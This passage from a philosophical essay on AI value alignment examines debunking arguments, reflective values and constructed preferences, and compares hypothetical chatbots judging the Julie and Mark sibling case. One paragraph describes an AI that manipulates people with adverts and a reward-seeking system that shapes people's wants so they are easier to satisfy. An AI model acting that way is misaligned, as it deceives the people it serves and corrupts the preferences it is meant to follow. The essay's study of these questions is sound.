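But prejudices are dispositions too. The hiring director's bias affects whom she hires, yet it would be strange to say that she *values* turning down non-white candidates when she would be ashamed to learn that she does it. Defenders of this view need some way to separate values from biases. The natural way is to ask which dispositions people would approve of on reflection, and then what counts as a value depends mostly on that reflection.

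Even intuitions that people approve of may be poor guides to what is right. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then find out that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one species does grow there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill, because it shaped people's moral beliefs in ways that had nothing to do with whether the beliefs were true.

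Some of these arguments challenge only particular views. Joshua Greene uses one against judgments that follow moral rules regardless of consequences, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use one against egoism. Joyce and Sharon Street challenge moral beliefs in general. Dale and Saad observe that if our moral beliefs were hopelessly wrong, we couldn't even guess what AI should be aligned with. But they consider these broad arguments the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs.

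Revulsion at incest is an obvious candidate for a narrow argument. Children of close relatives are more likely to have genetic disorders, so evolution may have favoured people who found sex with siblings disgusting. The disgust would remain even when contraception made children very unlikely, as in the story of Julie and Mark. If this is why people find the story disgusting, their disgust is poor evidence that Julie and Mark did wrong.

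However, the same disgust might protect children from sexual pressure within the family, which clearly matters morally. To debunk an intuition, one must show that it came from something morally irrelevant, and deciding what is relevant takes moral judgment. Debunking arguments can therefore undermine some intuitions only by relying on others.

A debunking argument also doesn't show that a value isn't someone's own. Dale and Saad point out that nobody would try to debunk the rules of etiquette, because people's attitudes settle what counts as polite. Similarly, if my values just are my dispositions, they remain mine however I came by them. Their origin might still give developers a reason not to build them into AI.

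Developers should be careful about letting AI make such corrections itself. A system that learns to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts might go on to reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason. Dale and Saad recommend erring toward AI that changes its values too little, because people can correct a system that is slow to improve but may not survive a powerful one that changes for the worse.

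### Values as what people would endorse on reflection

The hiring director would presumably reject her bias if she knew about it, but keep her belief in hiring the best candidate. This suggests that people's values are what they would endorse after careful thought with good information. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly ask people which of two values is wiser. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, more ambitiously, that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

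The main strength of this view is that it explains how people can be wrong about their values and find out. It also makes rationalization much less worrying. Someone can invent a reason after the fact that they would still accept on reflection, and the AI should learn that reason. Training on stated reasons would then go wrong only when people gave reasons they would later withdraw.

Reflection might change values a good deal. Dale and Saad imagine someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong, but who would give up this belief if she fully understood how evolution had produced it. On the reflective view, an AI shouldn't treat the belief as one of her considered values, even though she would state it sincerely today.

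It might also leave terrible values in place. As Gabriel notes, David Hume thought that someone could be rational and fully informed and still want anything at all. Some philosophers reply that a rational person wouldn't spend a lifetime counting blades of grass. But they disagree about which aims rationality requires, so a developer who relied on such a theory would be taking sides in an old dispute.

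Another worry is that reflection might not lead to a single conclusion. People in choice blindness experiments argued for the opposite of what they had just said, and some still leaned that way a week later. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambling. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If one argument can change a person's mind, then hearing the same ten arguments in a different order might change their conclusion.

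Even if this happens, reflection need not be arbitrary. The lasting shifts in political attitudes were small on average, and people are hard to mislead about things they know well. Most people would probably reject a bias like the director's on reflection, whatever order they heard the arguments in, but reflection may not settle how to balance privacy against security. Researchers could give similar groups the same information in different orders over several months, then check which disagreements remained. A cautious developer could train AI on the conclusions that the groups reached regardless of order and leave the other questions open.

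An AI that guides people's reflection could also manipulate it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. A system rewarded for satisfying people can earn more reward by giving them wants that are easier to satisfy. Anyone who aligns AI with reflective values therefore needs to specify which influences on reflection are legitimate, a question experiments can't settle.

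### Values that people make by stating them

Perhaps people often have no definite value until someone asks, and they construct one to answer. This fits the choice blindness results well, and it also fits the idea that people commit themselves by explaining themselves. A father who tells his children that honesty matters more than kindness may never have ranked the two before, but if he sticks to what he said, he now ranks honesty higher.

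If people form their values in the act of stating them, the argument that AI would learn rationalizations instead of values fails. A statement can't misreport a value that didn't exist before it, so an AI trained on what people say would be learning their real values. Evidence that people construct their preferences is therefore evidence that, on some questions, they have no definite underlying values for AI to miss.

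The view can't be right about all values. If the hiring director says she believes in fairness and then ignores it for the rest of her career, saying so hasn't made it her value. For a stated value to be someone's own, they must at least act on it or accept criticism when they don't. People's answers to political questions were also mostly stable when nobody altered them, so they can't have been inventing a new value each time.

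The view also gives too much power to whoever asks the questions. A company seeking public approval for a chatbot that never criticizes users could ask people whether they value "encouragement", and a rival could ask whether they value "honest feedback". Under this view, both sets of answers would be real values, and both companies could claim to be aligned with the public.

The idea that people construct their values when asked is most plausible for questions they have rarely faced. Ten years ago, few people had an opinion about whether a chatbot should remind a lonely user that it isn't human, but most already had a view about cruelty to children.

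### Hard to measure, or nothing to measure?

The evidence on stated reasons supports the weak conclusion that people's values are hard to measure. Developers who rely on a single kind of evidence, such as explanations or quick choices, will get some values wrong. A much stronger conclusion would be that AI has nothing definite to be aligned with.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof supports only the weak conclusion. It shows that an observer can't work out what Alice wants from her play alone, but she wants something in both versions of the story. Similarly, the choice blindness experiments show that some opinions are easy to change, not that people have none.

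Spizzirri comes closer to the strong conclusion, calling the attempt to specify human values "ill-posed as a complete solution to alignment". The argument combines three problems:

- Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose.
- Some values conflict and have no common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. A content moderator may have to choose between free expression and users' safety, and any exact weighting would be arbitrary.
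- Powerful AI changes the world so much that old statements of value stop fitting it.

Spizzirri argues that solving any one of these problems requires solving the others first. For example, developers might weigh conflicting values against each other, but they can't determine the right weights from data on people's choices.

Yet Berlin held that people have several real values that conflict, which is almost the opposite of having none. A judge torn between mercy and deterrence cares about both. Spizzirri replies that an AI has to choose when it acts and can't refer every hard case to people. That is true, so even well-aligned AI will sometimes sacrifice something important. But so will the judge, and most decisions are not so finely balanced. The gap between facts and values isn't a special problem for AI either, since parents also have to teach their children right from wrong without being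 able to deduce it from what people do. Spizzirri accepts that current methods are very useful in practice and denies only that they are enough.

The point about changing circumstances is the best support for the strong conclusion, at least on some questions. Suppose people ask for AI to be "transparent", meaning that it should explain itself clearly. Later systems can give clear, convincing explanations that don't describe how they reached their answers, much as people do when they confabulate. Many of the people who asked for transparency had never needed to distinguish clear explanations from accurate ones, so there may be no fact about which they meant.

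A person probably has definite values on many questions but not on others. People in the kidney studies wavered mainly when the patients' claims were about equally strong. Developers can look for better evidence of what people value in the clear cases, but in the indefinite ones there is no answer to find, so they need a fair way for people to decide. Gabriel likewise thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than to discover the one true moral theory.

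### Three chatbots judge Julie and Mark

Developers could train one chatbot on people's verdicts, one on their stated reasons, and one on the judgments people reach after long reflection, then ask each whether Julie and Mark, siblings who secretly slept together and came to no harm, did something wrong. Nobody has run this experiment, but the studies of dumbfounding give some idea of what to expect.

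The chatbot trained on verdicts would say the act was wrong, because most people still call it wrong after reading answers to the usual objections. Its verdict would not depend on a reason, so those answers would make little difference. It would represent most people accurately, including those who can't explain their judgment. But it would condemn something two adults did in private because most people dislike it. Gabriel warns about this sort of preference, since following what people want for *other* people's sex lives can restrict those people's freedom.

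An AI's answer might also depend on whose behaviour its annotators were judging. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 Americans about a runaway mine train that would kill four people unless someone diverted it towards one. When a repairman or a robot made the decision, 71% thought it permissible to divert the train. When the description mentioned that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, 62% thought it permissible for the robot to divert the train, and 63% thought it permissible for the engineers to program it to. These differences are modest, and some were only on the edge of statistical significance. Still, they suggest that people's verdicts on Julie and Mark might not show what those people want a chatbot to say about the case.

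The chatbot trained on reasons is harder to predict. People often object that a child might have genetic disorders or that the siblings might hurt each other. If the chatbot applied those reasons and believed the story, in which none of this harm happens, it might conclude that Julie and Mark did nothing wrong. The original argument predicts this failure, in which an AI follows people's reasons to a conclusion that most of them reject.

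But a chatbot could also learn that *risking* harm is wrong, and then it would call the siblings reckless. Or it could learn from people who wrote "because it's incest" and repeat their verdict. One could test what it had learned by changing the story to make Julie and Mark old friends instead of siblings. Most people would presumably see nothing wrong. A chatbot that had learned "it could ruin their relationship" might object anyway, while one that had learned "it could ruin a family" would not. How far the chatbot departed from people's judgments would depend on how loosely they had stated their reasons.

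The chatbot trained on reflective judgments might have no single answer to learn. In the original interviews, a short discussion didn't change most people's minds, but after months of thought, some might decide that their disgust was left over from evolution and that the siblings did nothing wrong. Others might decide that families are safer when everyone treats siblings as off limits, and that Julie and Mark shouldn't have made an exception for themselves. If careful people reached both conclusions, the chatbot should report and explain the disagreement.

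| Training data | The story as told | The same story about two old friends | Two siblings ask in advance whether they should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Wrong | Fine | No |
| Stated reasons | Fine if only actual harm matters, wrong if risk does | Fine, or possibly reckless | No, because it could go badly |
| Reflective judgments | People disagree | Fine | Almost certainly no |

All three chatbots would probably give the same advice to siblings who asked beforehand. In the story everything turns out well, but real siblings can't know that it will, so the risk is a good reason not to do it. The chatbots would differ more if Julie asked them the next morning whether she had done something terrible. The first would tell her she had, the second might reassure her, and the third would explain why thoughtful people disagree. Developers would learn something useful by showing people all three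 replies and asking which one they would want their own sister to receive.
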